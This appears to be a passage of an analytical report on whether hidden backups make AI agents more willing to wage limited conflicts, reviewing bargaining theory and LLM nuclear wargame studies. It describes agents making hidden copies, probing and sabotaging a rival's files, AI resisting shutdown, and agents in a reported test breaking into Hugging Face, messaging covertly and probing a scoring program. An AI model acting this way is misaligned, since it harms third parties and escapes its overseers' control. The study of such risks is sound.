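Agents might still misjudge each other. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* explains why people would struggle to estimate their chances in a war with artificial general intelligence. A score on a multiple-choice test does not translate into a chance of winning. Nobody has fought such a war, AI systems often use surprising strategies in unfamiliar conditions, and developers have little insight into how a system will pursue its goals. Two agents built from similar models would probably understand each other better than people and AI would, but they would still have no earlier conflicts to learn from.

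An agent that doubts it could find every copy of its rival has enough reason to hold back from all-out conflict, even if it cannot predict who would win. Knowing little about the rival increases that doubt. The dangerous case is an agent that has broken into its rival's systems and wrongly concluded that it has found every copy.

### Why agents might fight instead of making a deal

Most AI agents have no quarrel with each other. Two agents that want the same computing power do, but they could divide it and avoid the damage of a fight. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, written for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) ask why intelligent and rational agents would ever end up in a costly conflict, which they define as one where every agent involved would have preferred some other outcome. They give three causes: the agents may have private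 information that they have a motive to hide, be unable to commit to a settlement, or fail to coordinate on one of several settlements.

A calculation based on the bargaining model that Goldstein uses shows how the first cause interacts with backups. Two sides dispute resources worth 1. A war destroys a share d of them and the winner takes the rest, so each side's expected value from war is its chance of winning multiplied by (1 − d). If both sides put their chances at 50 percent and a war would destroy 20 percent of the resources, each expects 0.4 from fighting, and any division that gives each side more than 0.4 is better for both.

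Suppose each side thinks it has a 52 percent chance of winning. If war destroys 20 percent of what they are fighting over, each expects to get 41.6 percent of the original value by fighting, so they can still agree on a division. If war destroys only 2 percent, each expects about 51 percent. No division can give both sides that much, so they fight. A backup reduces what an agent loses in a conflict, so a smaller disagreement about the odds is enough to prevent a deal. This reason to expect more fighting does not depend on Snyder's argument.

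Computing power also makes the commitment problem worse, because whoever gets it becomes stronger. Goldstein compares this to bargaining over high ground such as the Golan Heights in 1967, where control would have given either side a decisive advantage. An agent that gives up a hundred chips today will face a more capable rival next month, and the rival cannot easily commit to asking for nothing more.

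Clifton and colleagues also consider conflict that is harmful by human standards but not by the agents' own. Two agents might wreck a service that thousands of people use, and both might be content with the result. Better information or more reliable promises would not prevent such a conflict, since neither agent wants to avoid it. An agent might even value its rival's loss in itself.

Agents with the same owner are the clearest exception, because the owner can settle their disputes and has reason to. The premise is more plausible for agents that serve competing companies or hostile governments, or that have escaped their owners' control.

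### Why an all-out reply is hard to believe

An agent that answered a small theft with all-out conflict would lose far more than it could recover, because it would put its own data centers, money and partners at risk. Its rival therefore has little reason to take a threat of all-out conflict seriously.

Software might make such threats more believable than people can. A president may back down, but a developer could write a rule that made its agent respond to any sabotage with full force, and the agent could show the rule to its rivals. If they believed it, they would never attack, and the agent would never have to follow the rule.

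A rival would have trouble believing that an agent would follow a written rule, though. An agent's behavior comes mostly from its weights, and nobody can yet read weights well enough to be sure it would comply. The rival also could not check that the rule it saw was the one in use.

The rule would also endanger its owner. Suppose a data center has fifty minor faults a year and the agent has a 1 percent chance of mistaking each one for sabotage. The agent would then have about a 39 percent chance each year of starting an all-out conflict by mistake. A rival that had done this arithmetic would doubt that any sensible owner had adopted the rule.

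The premise that a threat of all-out reply is not credible can conflict with the premise that neither agent can eliminate the other. The more an agent's backup protects, the less the agent loses by replying heavily. If its exposed assets were worth only 5, it would gain from an all-out reply that recovered 10, even if it lost them all. The threat therefore lacks credibility only when the agent has valuable assets that its backup does not cover.

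### Whether a small reply would be enough

A victim that cannot credibly threaten all-out conflict might still deter an attacker with a smaller reply, as India tried to do after 2016. Lindsay and Gartzke (2016), in *Cybersecurity and Cross-Domain Deterrence*, explain why this is difficult with computer attacks. A government can display a nuclear weapon without making it less effective, so the weapon works well as a warning. A computer attack depends on secrecy, because if the victim reveals the flaw it would exploit next time, its attacker can fix it. A vague threat of hacking is much less credible.

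Lindsay and Gartzke think that stable nuclear deterrence limits how severe computer attacks become, since a catastrophic attack on infrastructure might bring an unacceptable response. Below that limit, a rival can "design around" a threat by choosing a method that the threat does not cover. The United States used the Stuxnet software to try to disrupt Iran's nuclear program without starting a war. Such new methods multiply in low-level conflict, where governments have not yet worked out credible warnings. Their argument is close to Snyder's claim, and their chapter *Coercion through Cyberspace* revisits the paradox by name.

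The victim also has to know whom to punish. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* models a defender that faces several possible attackers and gets only a noisy signal of who attacked. If one attacker becomes more aggressive, the defender suspects it more and the others less, which makes the others more aggressive too.

Suppose three agents are equally likely to have carried out an attack, and then one becomes three times as active. Its share of the suspicion rises from 33 to 60 percent, and each of the others' shares falls to 20 percent. A defender that wants to punish only the guilty will now probably leave the other two alone. One reckless agent in a data center could therefore lead to more sabotage by all three.

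*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that attackers' abilities may improve faster than defenders'. Coercion by AI systems could then become easier, more widespread and perhaps harder to detect.

But a defender has other ways to discourage attacks. *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* argues that the comparison with nuclear deterrence is misleading, because much harmful behavior online is more like crime, which states deter imperfectly. Besides punishment, the article describes three methods that don't depend heavily on knowing who the attacker is. A defender can make attacks fail, be so closely connected to the attacker that an attack harms both, or rely on norms against certain acts. A victim can also punish an attacker without a computer attack. An agent could cancel a contract, ask a bank to freeze a payment or complain to the company that runs the data center.

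Backups strengthen the first of these means. If sabotage stops a victim's work for a week and gains the attacker 10, a victim that can restore its files within a day cuts the gain to about 1.4. A backup that makes an agent hard to eliminate may therefore also make it a poor target for sabotage. Backups do not protect against theft, since the thief keeps what it has copied.

Poor attribution should also encourage probing and sabotage more than open coercion. An agent that steals or sabotages quietly may escape suspicion, but one that demands a hundred chips reveals to its victim who would benefit.

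### Limits that machines may not share

A limited attack stays limited only if both sides can recognize where to stop. Schelling called such stopping places focal points, meaning solutions that stand out enough for people to settle on them without talking. Goldstein quotes Schelling's example of an island, where an army that stops at the water's edge has chosen a line that its opponent will recognize, while any line partway across a plain would be arbitrary.

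Goldstein worries that AI and humans would lack such lines. Many limits on war protect things that both sides have, such as cities, civilians and territory. AI systems may have none of these, in which case the two sides could not agree to spare each other's cities. Goldstein suggests creating more similarities between them, perhaps even by giving AI systems physical territory.

He models the choice between limited and total war as a game in which each side wants to match the other. If both keep the war limited, each gets 0.4. If both fight a total war, each gets 0.1. If only one fights a total war, it gets 0.3 and the other gets 0.

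Let r be the probability that the opponent will keep to the limits. A side that also keeps to them expects 0.4 × r, and a side that goes all-out expects 0.3 × r + 0.1 × (1 − r). These are equal when r is 0.5, so each side will keep to the limits only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same, even though both prefer a limited war. Focal points help by raising r.

Two agents may find focal points more easily than an agent and a government would. Both use accounts, quotas and networks, and each can tell its rival's test systems from the ones customers use. But the most obvious line, between reading a rival's files and altering them, is hard to enforce. Lindsay and Gartzke note that attackers use the same methods to collect intelligence and to disrupt infrastructure. An agent that discovers an intruder therefore may not know whether it came to collect intelligence or to prepare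 an attack.

AI-enabled weapons could also make fighting faster and more complex, leaving people with less control. Johnson (2024), in *Revisiting the ‘stability–instability paradox’ in AI-enabled warfare*, uses two fictional crises over Taiwan to illustrate how this could lead the United States and China into a nuclear exchange that neither intended. He criticizes the red-line reading of Snyder, which he calls dominant, and prefers a brinkmanship reading that he credits to Christopher Watterson.

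Johnson says the stories illustrate this danger but do not predict it. They show how a limit could fail, but not how often it would. His point about speed probably applies more strongly to software agents than to armies. In Schram's model the risk of an accident grows over months of fighting, but two software agents could trade blows ten times in a minute, before either owner read the first alert.

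Limits can also become outdated, a problem critics have raised about mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), the proposal to deter AI monopolies by threatening sabotage. Continuing progress in hardware and algorithms would make the arrangement temporary. A state might use the number of chips to judge whether a rival's project had gone too far, but the same number of chips will do much more in two years. *Against racing to AGI* also argues that MAIM would work only if the key decision-makers already believed in it, and that there is always "someone who doesn't get the word". The paper still grants that an unrestrained race would raise the risk of escalation too, and that deterrence could buy time to solve technical safety problems.

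Small conflicts between states may also lead to larger ones. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) examines three ways smaller wars could affect the chance of a great-power war as AI improves, including by serving as testing grounds for AI weapons, and concludes that all three are likely to raise that chance. They can also reinforce each other, because weapons tested in one war could make a great power's proxies more capable and give that power more reason to get involved. But the paper acknowledges that great powers can deny responsibility for their proxies, which can slow escalation, and that Cold War rivals de-escalated under sustained pressure.

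Healey and Jervis (2020), in *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability*, think the effect depends on the circumstances. In calm periods, computer attacks can relieve pressure by giving leaders a nonlethal option when they feel they must do something. When relations are worse, other mechanisms can make the same capabilities dangerous, and conditions may change quickly. Two agents that have respected limits through a year of minor probing may therefore still know little about how the other would behave in a serious crisis.

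If limits are unclear, small attacks become riskier, so a careful agent makes fewer of them. This weakens the paradox, but the attacks that still happen are more likely to escalate.

### Agents that will meet again

A small attack that succeeds today may cost the attacker its victim's cooperation for years. Suppose that two agents trade data, and that the trade is worth 1 a month to each. One could gain 10 by a single act of sabotage, but the other would find out and stop trading for good. Let δ be the chance, each month, that the relationship would otherwise last another month. The attacker's expected loss is then

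δ / (1 − δ)

Sabotage is worthwhile if δ is 0.85, which makes the loss about 5.7, but not if δ is 0.95, which makes the loss 19. Secure backups raise δ because an agent with a backup can expect to be around for longer, and in this respect they make agents more careful with each other.

The effect depends on whether the victim can recognize its attacker if they meet again. Software can return under a new name, with new accounts and no record. If other agents treated newcomers as well as old partners, an attacker could escape its reputation by changing its name. Agents can prevent this by trusting newcomers with little at first, so that an agent that abandons its name also loses the trust it has earned. In Case A the attacker also has data centers and customers, which would be harder to disguise.

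The people who direct an agent may also think less far ahead than the agent could. A company under pressure to finish a product by December may tell its agent to get the chips now and worry about partners later. Some agents last only for one task, so they gain nothing from a reputation.

Long relationships can also sustain feuds. An agent that expects to face many rivals over many years has a reason to punish the first one severely, to deter the rest. If two agents both reason this way, they may retaliate against each other indefinitely. Governments change and their members forget, but agents that always restore the same records might do neither. Repeated interaction therefore discourages small attacks much more between agents that could gain from cooperation than between agents that have only a dispute.

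### The reassurance argument

An agent that fears destruction has a reason to attack first, and a backup can remove that reason. If an agent's only copy sits in a data center that its rival can reach, any probe might be the start of its destruction, so it has to worry about every one, like a gunman in Wohlstetter's duel. An agent that knows it will survive can wait and find out what the intruder wanted.

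Goldstein's game shows how large this effect might be. A backup helps an agent most in its worst outcome, when it holds back and its opponent goes all-out, because it can then recover from the surprise. Suppose a backup raises the value of that outcome from 0 to 0.08 and leaves the others unchanged. If r is the probability that the opponent holds back, an agent that holds back now expects 0.4 × r + 0.08 × (1 − r). This is better than going all-out whenever r is above about 17 percent, compared with 50 percent without backups. An agent can therefore do better by holding back even when it thinks its opponent will probably go all-out.

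The argument also applies to conflicts between AI systems and people. Many safety researchers want powerful AI systems to have an off-switch, but Goldstein points out that a system might resist one because it cannot pursue its goals while it is off. He thinks compromise would be hard because agreeing to the switch makes the system less powerful. If people reliably kept the system's weights and it expected to run again, a shutdown would only be an interruption. The system would then have less reason to resist, but it would still have some because it would lose time and influence.

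A secure backup reassures only agents that fight out of fear. An agent that wants its rival's chips will want them just as much after making a backup. Backups therefore reduce the motive for desperate attacks but may encourage opportunistic ones. The Cold War gives some support to the first effect, since the Berlin crises came before the Soviet Union had a secure arsenal and Europe became calmer once it did. Pakistan's greater boldness over Kashmir after the 1998 nuclear tests gives some support to the second.

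The most dangerous period is while an agent is still making its backup. Goldstein explains that a declining power may start a preventive war before its rival becomes stronger, as Israel did on a small scale in 1981 when it bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor. He thinks sudden shifts are especially dangerous because rivals have no time to adjust their bargains. A backup could cause such a shift, since an agent may be easy to eliminate on Monday and nearly impossible by Friday. An opponent that saw the copying would have a few days to act. Governments might also treat secret copying as a hostile act, whatever the agent's reasons.

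### Two agents and one computing budget

Two companies share a cluster of 1,000 chips, and each has an agent, North or South, that manages its computing jobs. A scheduling program gives each agent 500 chips and passes on any that are idle. North wants another 100 chips for a month, which it values at 10. Each agent has a hidden copy and could wreck the other's data. In an all-out conflict, each would lose 1,000.

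North starts by probing: it marks routine jobs as urgent, runs slightly over its quota and tries an old password on South's storage. North loses almost nothing by taking these steps, and they might pass for mistakes. If South ignores them for two weeks, North learns that nobody is watching closely. If South asks the cluster's operator to enforce the quota, North learns that South can respond in a small way, and the dispute may end there.

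North then threatens to make South's jobs fail unless South gives up 100 chips. North has the problem that Lindsay and Gartzke describe. If it names the flaw it would use, South will fix it, but if it doesn't, South has little reason to believe the threat. North has also told South whom to suspect if anything fails. South refuses to give up the chips.

Finally, North tries limited sabotage by corrupting the files from which South's jobs restart after an interruption. Some of the jobs stall, and the scheduler gives their idle chips to North. South loses 10 over the month. South could wreck North's data in return, but it would then lose 1,000. Suppose South has no smaller reply and the sabotage has a 0.2 percent chance of leading to all-out conflict. By the earlier formula, North's expected value is 0.998 × 10 − 0.002 × 1,000, or about +8, so North can expect to gain from the sabotage.

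The table shows what happens to that value when one premise at a time is false.

| What changes | North's expected value |
|---|---|
| Nothing; all six premises are true | +8 |
| Neither agent has a backup, so an all-out conflict would cost North 5,000 | about 0 |
| North has little use for the chips, so they are worth only 1 to it | −1 |
| South would reply with all-out conflict if it identified North, which it has a 60% chance of doing | −596 |
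| The operator has a 60% chance of identifying North and would cut its quota, leaving it 20 worse off | −10 |
| South may mistake the sabotage for the start of an all-out attack, so the chance of all-out conflict is 5% | −40.5 |
| South has a 60% chance of identifying North and would stop trading data worth 19 to it | −3.4 |

North needs all six premises to be true, so the outcome depends on the one most likely to be false. On a shared cluster, that is the premise that the victim has no adequate small reply. The operator can see who uses the chips and cut a quota without starting an all-out conflict. North's expected value falls below zero once the operator has more than about a 27 percent chance of identifying North. The most extreme figure in the table is for an all-out reply, but South would be foolish to make one, and North knows that.

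Better records of who changed which file would discourage North more than removing the backups would, and the operator could introduce them without anyone's agreement. Removing the backups would only bring North's expected value down to about zero, and neither company could verify that the other had deleted its copies.

The result would be different if fifty agents shared the cluster and the records did not show which of them had altered South's files. Each agent would be only 2 percent likely to be guilty, so the operator could not fairly punish any of them. South could still protect itself by keeping a second copy of the files, which would let its jobs restart within minutes and leave few chips idle. Two agents that belonged to hostile governments and ran on separate hardware would have no common operator to appeal to. Each would have to find its own limited response, and Snyder's argument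 would be more likely to hold.

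## What simulations and incidents show about present AI models

The six premises assume agents that weigh a gain against the risk of disaster. To examine whether today's language models do this, researchers have begun putting them in charge of imaginary states in a crisis. The states have nuclear weapons rather than backups, so the results are only indirect evidence about software agents.

The first such studies date from 2024. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) ran wargames among invented countries controlled by language models. According to the summary in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), most models escalated, some fell into arms races, and a few games ended in nuclear use. Escalation was sudden and followed no reliable pattern. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth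 and colleagues, 2024) compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China that offered no nuclear options. Jensen and colleagues write that the models could be more aggressive than the experts, while Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, calls them "significantly more aggressive".

### Twenty-one simulated nuclear crises

Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

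State Alpha had 1,944 nuclear warheads and 16 army divisions, while State Beta had 347 warheads and 140 divisions. The dispute varied across seven scenarios. In one, allies were watching for signs of weakness, and in another, mining permits would go to whichever side held more territory after 15 turns.

On each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced an action and privately chose its real one, which could be different. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 actions that ranged from complete surrender through sanctions, conventional war and limited nuclear strikes to a nuclear attack on the enemy's cities. Payne gave each action a value between −95 and 1,000, but the models saw only descriptions in words. Actions at the nuclear levels also had a 5 to 15 percent chance of accidentally becoming more extreme, and only the side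 that had the accident learned that the escalation was unintended.

Under the scoring rules, territory shifted toward whichever side chose the more escalatory action, in proportion to the gap between the two choices. A side that got five points ahead won immediately.

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Games in which it reached the level of tactical nuclear use | Deliberate choices of all-out nuclear war |
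|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% | 0 |

At least one side reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 20 of the 21 games. Payne counts every choice valued at 450 or more, which includes two high-level threats that involve no explosion, so the total may include a few games in which nobody fired a nuclear weapon. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two times GPT-5.2 chose a less severe action that the accident rule escalated.

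The models' behavior in Payne's games looks like the paradox. Snyder counted limited nuclear strikes among the lower levels of violence, and the models used them freely but almost always stopped short of the top level. In 10 of its 14 games, Claude's highest choice was 850, a threat against the enemy's cities, and it never went higher in any game. But a model might also stop there because its training discourages mass killing, or because the threat was enough to win. To connect the pattern to Snyder's argument, Payne would have needed to run other games in which one side could disarm the other, and to find more limited attacks when neither side could.

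### Why nobody gave ground

No model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession, from a symbolic gesture to surrender. The mildest action any model chose was to return all forces to their starting positions, which happened 45 times. Models that were losing either escalated or kept fighting at a lower intensity.

Payne finds this alarming and suggests that training may make escalation easier to learn than surrender. A simpler explanation is the scoring. A concession had a lower value than any military action, so conceding meant losing territory whenever the opponent acted more forcefully, and the rules didn't reward a settlement. In a real dispute, both sides would avoid the losses from fighting by making a deal.

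The rules also favored using tactical nuclear weapons. Until one side had used such a weapon, a threat against cities, nominally worth 850, counted as only 350. A side that had fired a tactical weapon therefore gained far more territory from threatening a city. Models that used nuclear weapons early had an advantage, whether or not they had worked this out.

Payne also reports that threats provoked counter-escalation more often than compliance. He counted 285 explicit threats of the form "if you do this, I will do that", and the opponent de-escalated on the next turn after 77 of them, or 27 percent. The other 208 cases are not all counter-escalation, because they include opponents that carried on as before. GPT-5.2 issued 241 of the 285 threats and was known for not following through, so the total mostly describes how opponents treated one unconvincing player. The 27 percent figure also needs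 a comparison with turns on which nobody made a threat. If opponents de-escalated on only 15 percent of those turns, threats would have worked fairly often.

Actual nuclear use had even less effect on opponents. After one side chose nuclear use at the tactical level or above, its opponent de-escalated in 4 of 28 cases (14 percent) in the appendix's count, though the main text gives 18 percent.

The games give clearer evidence about keeping conflicts limited. A limited conflict depends on each side being able to predict roughly what the other will do, and announcements can make that possible. At low levels of conflict, Claude did what it had announced 84 percent of the time. In the middle range, from a nuclear demonstration to a limited nuclear strike, it went further than announced 70 percent of the time. Gemini's actions matched its announcements only half the time overall, and at every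 level it sometimes went further than announced.

Accidents, which happened in 18 of the 21 games, made this worse. Opponents treated them as deliberate, and no model told its opponent that an escalation had been unintended, although the instructions prompted models to consider doing so. Two software agents that behaved this way would have trouble keeping a small conflict from escalating, regardless of what their backups protected.

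### Whether credibility sped up the fighting

Payne claims that high mutual credibility accelerated conflict in his games, whereas deterrence theory suggests that two sides should be cautious when they believe each other's threats. If he is right, agents might be more dangerous when they can make their threats believable, for example by showing each other the rules they would follow.

The claim depends on the three games in which a model played itself.

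| Pairing | Credibility on both sides | First turn at a nuclear level | Length of game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude against Claude | High | 4 | 7 turns |
| GPT-5.2 against GPT-5.2 | High | 6 | 40 turns |
| Gemini against Gemini | Low | 1 | 9 turns |

The two high-credibility pairs had opposite results. Claude's game ended within seven turns, while GPT-5.2's ran to the 40-turn limit and neither side did more than state that it was considering nuclear weapons. Payne lists the GPT-5.2 game as becoming nuclear on turn 6, so the column must count such statements as well as the use of weapons. By that measure, the low-credibility pair's game became nuclear first, on turn 1, the reverse of what the claim predicts.

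The comparison has only one game per model, each with a different scenario. Claude's game set a rising power against a declining one, GPT-5.2's tested alliances, and Gemini's was a contest over mining permits, the only one with a deadline. Any of these differences could explain why one game went faster than another. The record of the Gemini game is also inconsistent, since Payne quotes the model from turn 16 of a game that he lists as lasting nine turns. The comparison doesn't establish anything about credibility. A useful test would have the same model play the same scenario many times with different reputations.

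### Whether either side could lose its weapons

The paradox requires both sides to have weapons that survive an attack. Payne's appendices describe how fighting wore down each side's forces, and neither side could disarm the other with a single strike. In the heaviest nuclear exchange, a side lost at most 18 percent of its nuclear strength in a turn. An adjustment for which side was stronger could then reduce that loss to about a third or double it. If the losses came from Beta's 347 warheads, it would have had about 285 left after one such turn, or about 220 in the worst case. The loss also depended on the average of the two sides' actions, so a surprise attack on an opponent that was holding back destroyed less than an exchange in which both fired.

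In one scenario, both players received instructions that contradicted this. According to the instructions, the enemy was about to launch and "the side that strikes first will likely survive and dominate". Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war on turn 4 of that scenario. A model that believed its instructions had the same motive to strike first as Wohlstetter's gunman, even though the simulation's actual rules gave it a secure arsenal.

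Surviving weapons were also of little use, because a large enough gain in territory ended the game before the loser could fire back. In Claude's game against itself, one side was almost four points behind on turn 5. Two turns later it threatened the other side's cities while the other made a smaller nuclear threat, and it won outright. Launching everything meant an automatic loss only if the opponent also launched everything on the same turn. The players' forces were therefore something like an agent's hidden backup, because they survived but often could not be used to punish the attacker.

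The same difficulty appears in *Age of LLM* (2026), a strategy game for two models, where 78 percent of games under the later rules involved nuclear weapons. The developers first called this a failure of deterrence, but withdrew the description because launches took effect secretly, so the losing side had no warning to respond to. They also found that no losing model fired first as a precaution, even when it had a working missile silo. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) had nine models play a game in which only one side had nuclear weapons, and launching them destroyed the opponent and won the game. This is an extreme form of Snyder's unstable balance. But the game cannot be compared with Payne's, because the dispute, the rules and most of the models are different.

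### The last turn

GPT-5.2 reached the tactical nuclear level in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. It lost every game against another model when there was no deadline, but won three quarters of its games when there was one. On the final turn of the contest over mining permits, it wrote that it was behind and that there was "no future turn to recover".

An agent with a secure backup, like a player in an open-ended game, can usually expect another turn. GPT-5.2's restraint in the open-ended games therefore fits the reassurance argument that an agent that will survive has less need to act desperately. But its opponents took advantage of that restraint. Claude won all three of its open-ended games against GPT-5.2, partly because Claude had learned that GPT-5.2 rarely carried out its threats.

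But the scenarios with deadlines differed in other ways. One told players that their government would be overthrown and that "all options must be considered", and another was the one about an imminent attack. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the story. Jensen and colleagues tested a similar story separately, by adding sentences that said the state's survival was in danger and a strategic nuclear strike was possible. GPT-5.2 chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use only 4.2 percentage points more often, which suggests that the story alone did not cause the change in its behavior in Payne's games. The comparison is loose because their questions had no opponent, score or second turn.

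Payne suspects that GPT-5.2's usual restraint comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback, a stage of training that rewards answers people rate highly. He cannot confirm this without knowing how OpenAI trained the model. If he is right, the restraint is a habit that pressure can override, and an agent's restraint would depend on its training as well as on what it stood to lose.

### Tests that found less escalation

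League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, simulated a similar crisis between two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, with an old border dispute. In the first version, the models set their own goals and avoided war, although there were nuclear demonstrations that did not strike anyone. League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the models again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. In the third version, they told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the models used nuclear weapons.

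League and Dawson suspect that a game's objective matters more than the model's character, and Jervis made a similar point about states. In League and Dawson's games, extra weapons did not make Red aggressive until it also had a reason to change the status quo. But they ran each version only a few times. Unlike in Payne's games, players could invent their own moves and had no set goals at first, and League and Dawson do not know which difference mattered.

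Jensen and colleagues ran a much larger study, giving 151 short scenarios to eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, a successor to the Claude model that Payne used. In 76 of the scenarios, the model had to choose between doing nothing, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear weapons. They varied the countries and wording and repeated each question five times, collecting about 380,000 answers. Every model chose nuclear use in fewer than 2 percent of its answers about escalation, and Claude never did. Nuclear threats were more common, at 8 to 22 percent depending on the model.

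GPT-5.2 almost never used nuclear weapons when it answered a single question, but it used them in every deadline game that Payne ran. A developer that relied on the single-question test alone would be misled about how the model behaves against an opponent.

The answers also varied across repetitions. All five matched for only 43 percent of the escalation questions, and for 24 percent the same model chose a nuclear option in some repetitions and a nonnuclear one in others. With this much variation, a single game like those behind Payne's claim about credibility could easily have gone differently.

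Models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 percent of answers when they advised North Korea, 20 percent for Pakistan and 10 percent for the United States. India was near the bottom. The ranking resembles Kapur's account, in which the weaker nuclear power relies on the danger of escalation. But it probably reflects text about these countries in the models' training data, since a quarter of the answers for China in one sample mentioned its no-first-use policy.

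Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, criticize wargames without human players. They argue that the texts from which models learn strategy, including Schelling's and Jervis's, are mostly about threats and resolve, and that little has been written about how to calm a crisis. So in their view, such games show how models behave but very little about how people would. This is a serious objection to using the games to predict a war between governments. It matters less for a question about AI agents, because the models' behavior is what needs explaining. It is still unclear whether a model that plays a Cold War leader would act the same way when managing its own computing budget.

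Common Dreams' *AI Opted to Use Nuclear Weapons 95% of the Time* cites a New Scientist interview in which Tong Zhao of Princeton University suggests that models may not understand stakes as people do. In the earlier calculations, the loss from all-out conflict, L, deters an attacker. A model in Payne's game could lose only the game, so its boldness there may come from a very small L. An agent with real money and machines to lose might be more careful, or might fail to notice what it was risking.

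### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of their hacking skills. In August, METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* The report found that agents meant to be isolated from one another had exchanged messages on an unauthorized message board, and that many of them had joined the attack.

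The agents probed a real company and went well beyond their permissions. But METR concluded that the agents' main aim was apparently to learn how the test's scoring program worked. They had no dispute with Hugging Face, and METR's explanation does not depend on whether anyone could eliminate them or retaliate. Agents can start small attacks for reasons unrelated to the paradox, so a rise in such attacks would be weak evidence for it.

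The incident is more relevant to the question of who the parties to a conflict are. Agents that were meant to work separately acted together, so an opponent would have gained little by shutting down one of them. If agents pool their efforts like this, the group may survive an attack even when no member has a backup.

### An experiment that would test the argument

None of these studies varies whether a side can be disarmed while keeping the rest of the game the same, and none gives an agent a backup. The following design, which is original to this report, would do both.

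Two agents would share a cluster of chips, as North and South did in the earlier example. Each would have a long task and be scored on how much of it was completed, so losing machines or data would set back its assigned work. On each turn an agent could wait, offer a trade, give up chips, read its rival's files, spoil a few of its rival's jobs or attack everything its rival had. All-out attacks would not end the game. No operator would step in, because an adequate response to small attacks could hide the effect under study.

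The experimenter would then change three things independently.

| What changes | If Snyder's argument holds | If a backup mainly lowers the cost of losing | If a backup mainly reassures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both agents can strike back after an all-out attack, or neither can | With retaliation, fewer all-out attacks and more small ones | No prediction | No prediction |
| Both agents can be restored, or neither can | No change if retaliation stays the same | With backups, more attacks of both kinds | With backups, fewer all-out attacks made out of fear |
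| An attack can destroy 90 percent of an agent's other assets, or 10 percent | Fewer attacks of both kinds when more is exposed | A backup makes little difference when much is exposed | No clear prediction |

The game has three conditions with two settings each, which makes eight versions. In one version, agents could strike back but could not be restored. That would require a retaliation program that kept running after its owner was destroyed, much as a submarine can fire after its country has lost its cities. In another, agents could be restored but could not strike back, which resembles an ordinary backup. A further set of games would give the backup to only one side.

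The instructions would have to state these conditions accurately, unlike those in Payne's first-strike scenario, and the experimenter should ask each agent before play whether it could be eliminated. Models sometimes act to avoid being shut down, so the wording used to tell an agent that it cannot be restored might itself change its behavior. Testing several wordings would show whether it does. League and Dawson's third game is a reason to run the whole experiment twice, once with agents asked to finish their task and once with agents told to get more chips.

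The experiment would need many more games than Payne's 21. Suppose agents make a small attack in 10 percent of games without secure retaliation and in 15 percent with it. The experimenter would need about 690 games of each kind to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual standard of statistical significance. Each game sets all three conditions, so the same 1,400 or so games could test each condition separately, but measuring how the conditions interact would take several times as many. Jensen and colleagues' 380,000 answers suggest that this scale is manageable, although a long game costs far more to run than a single question.
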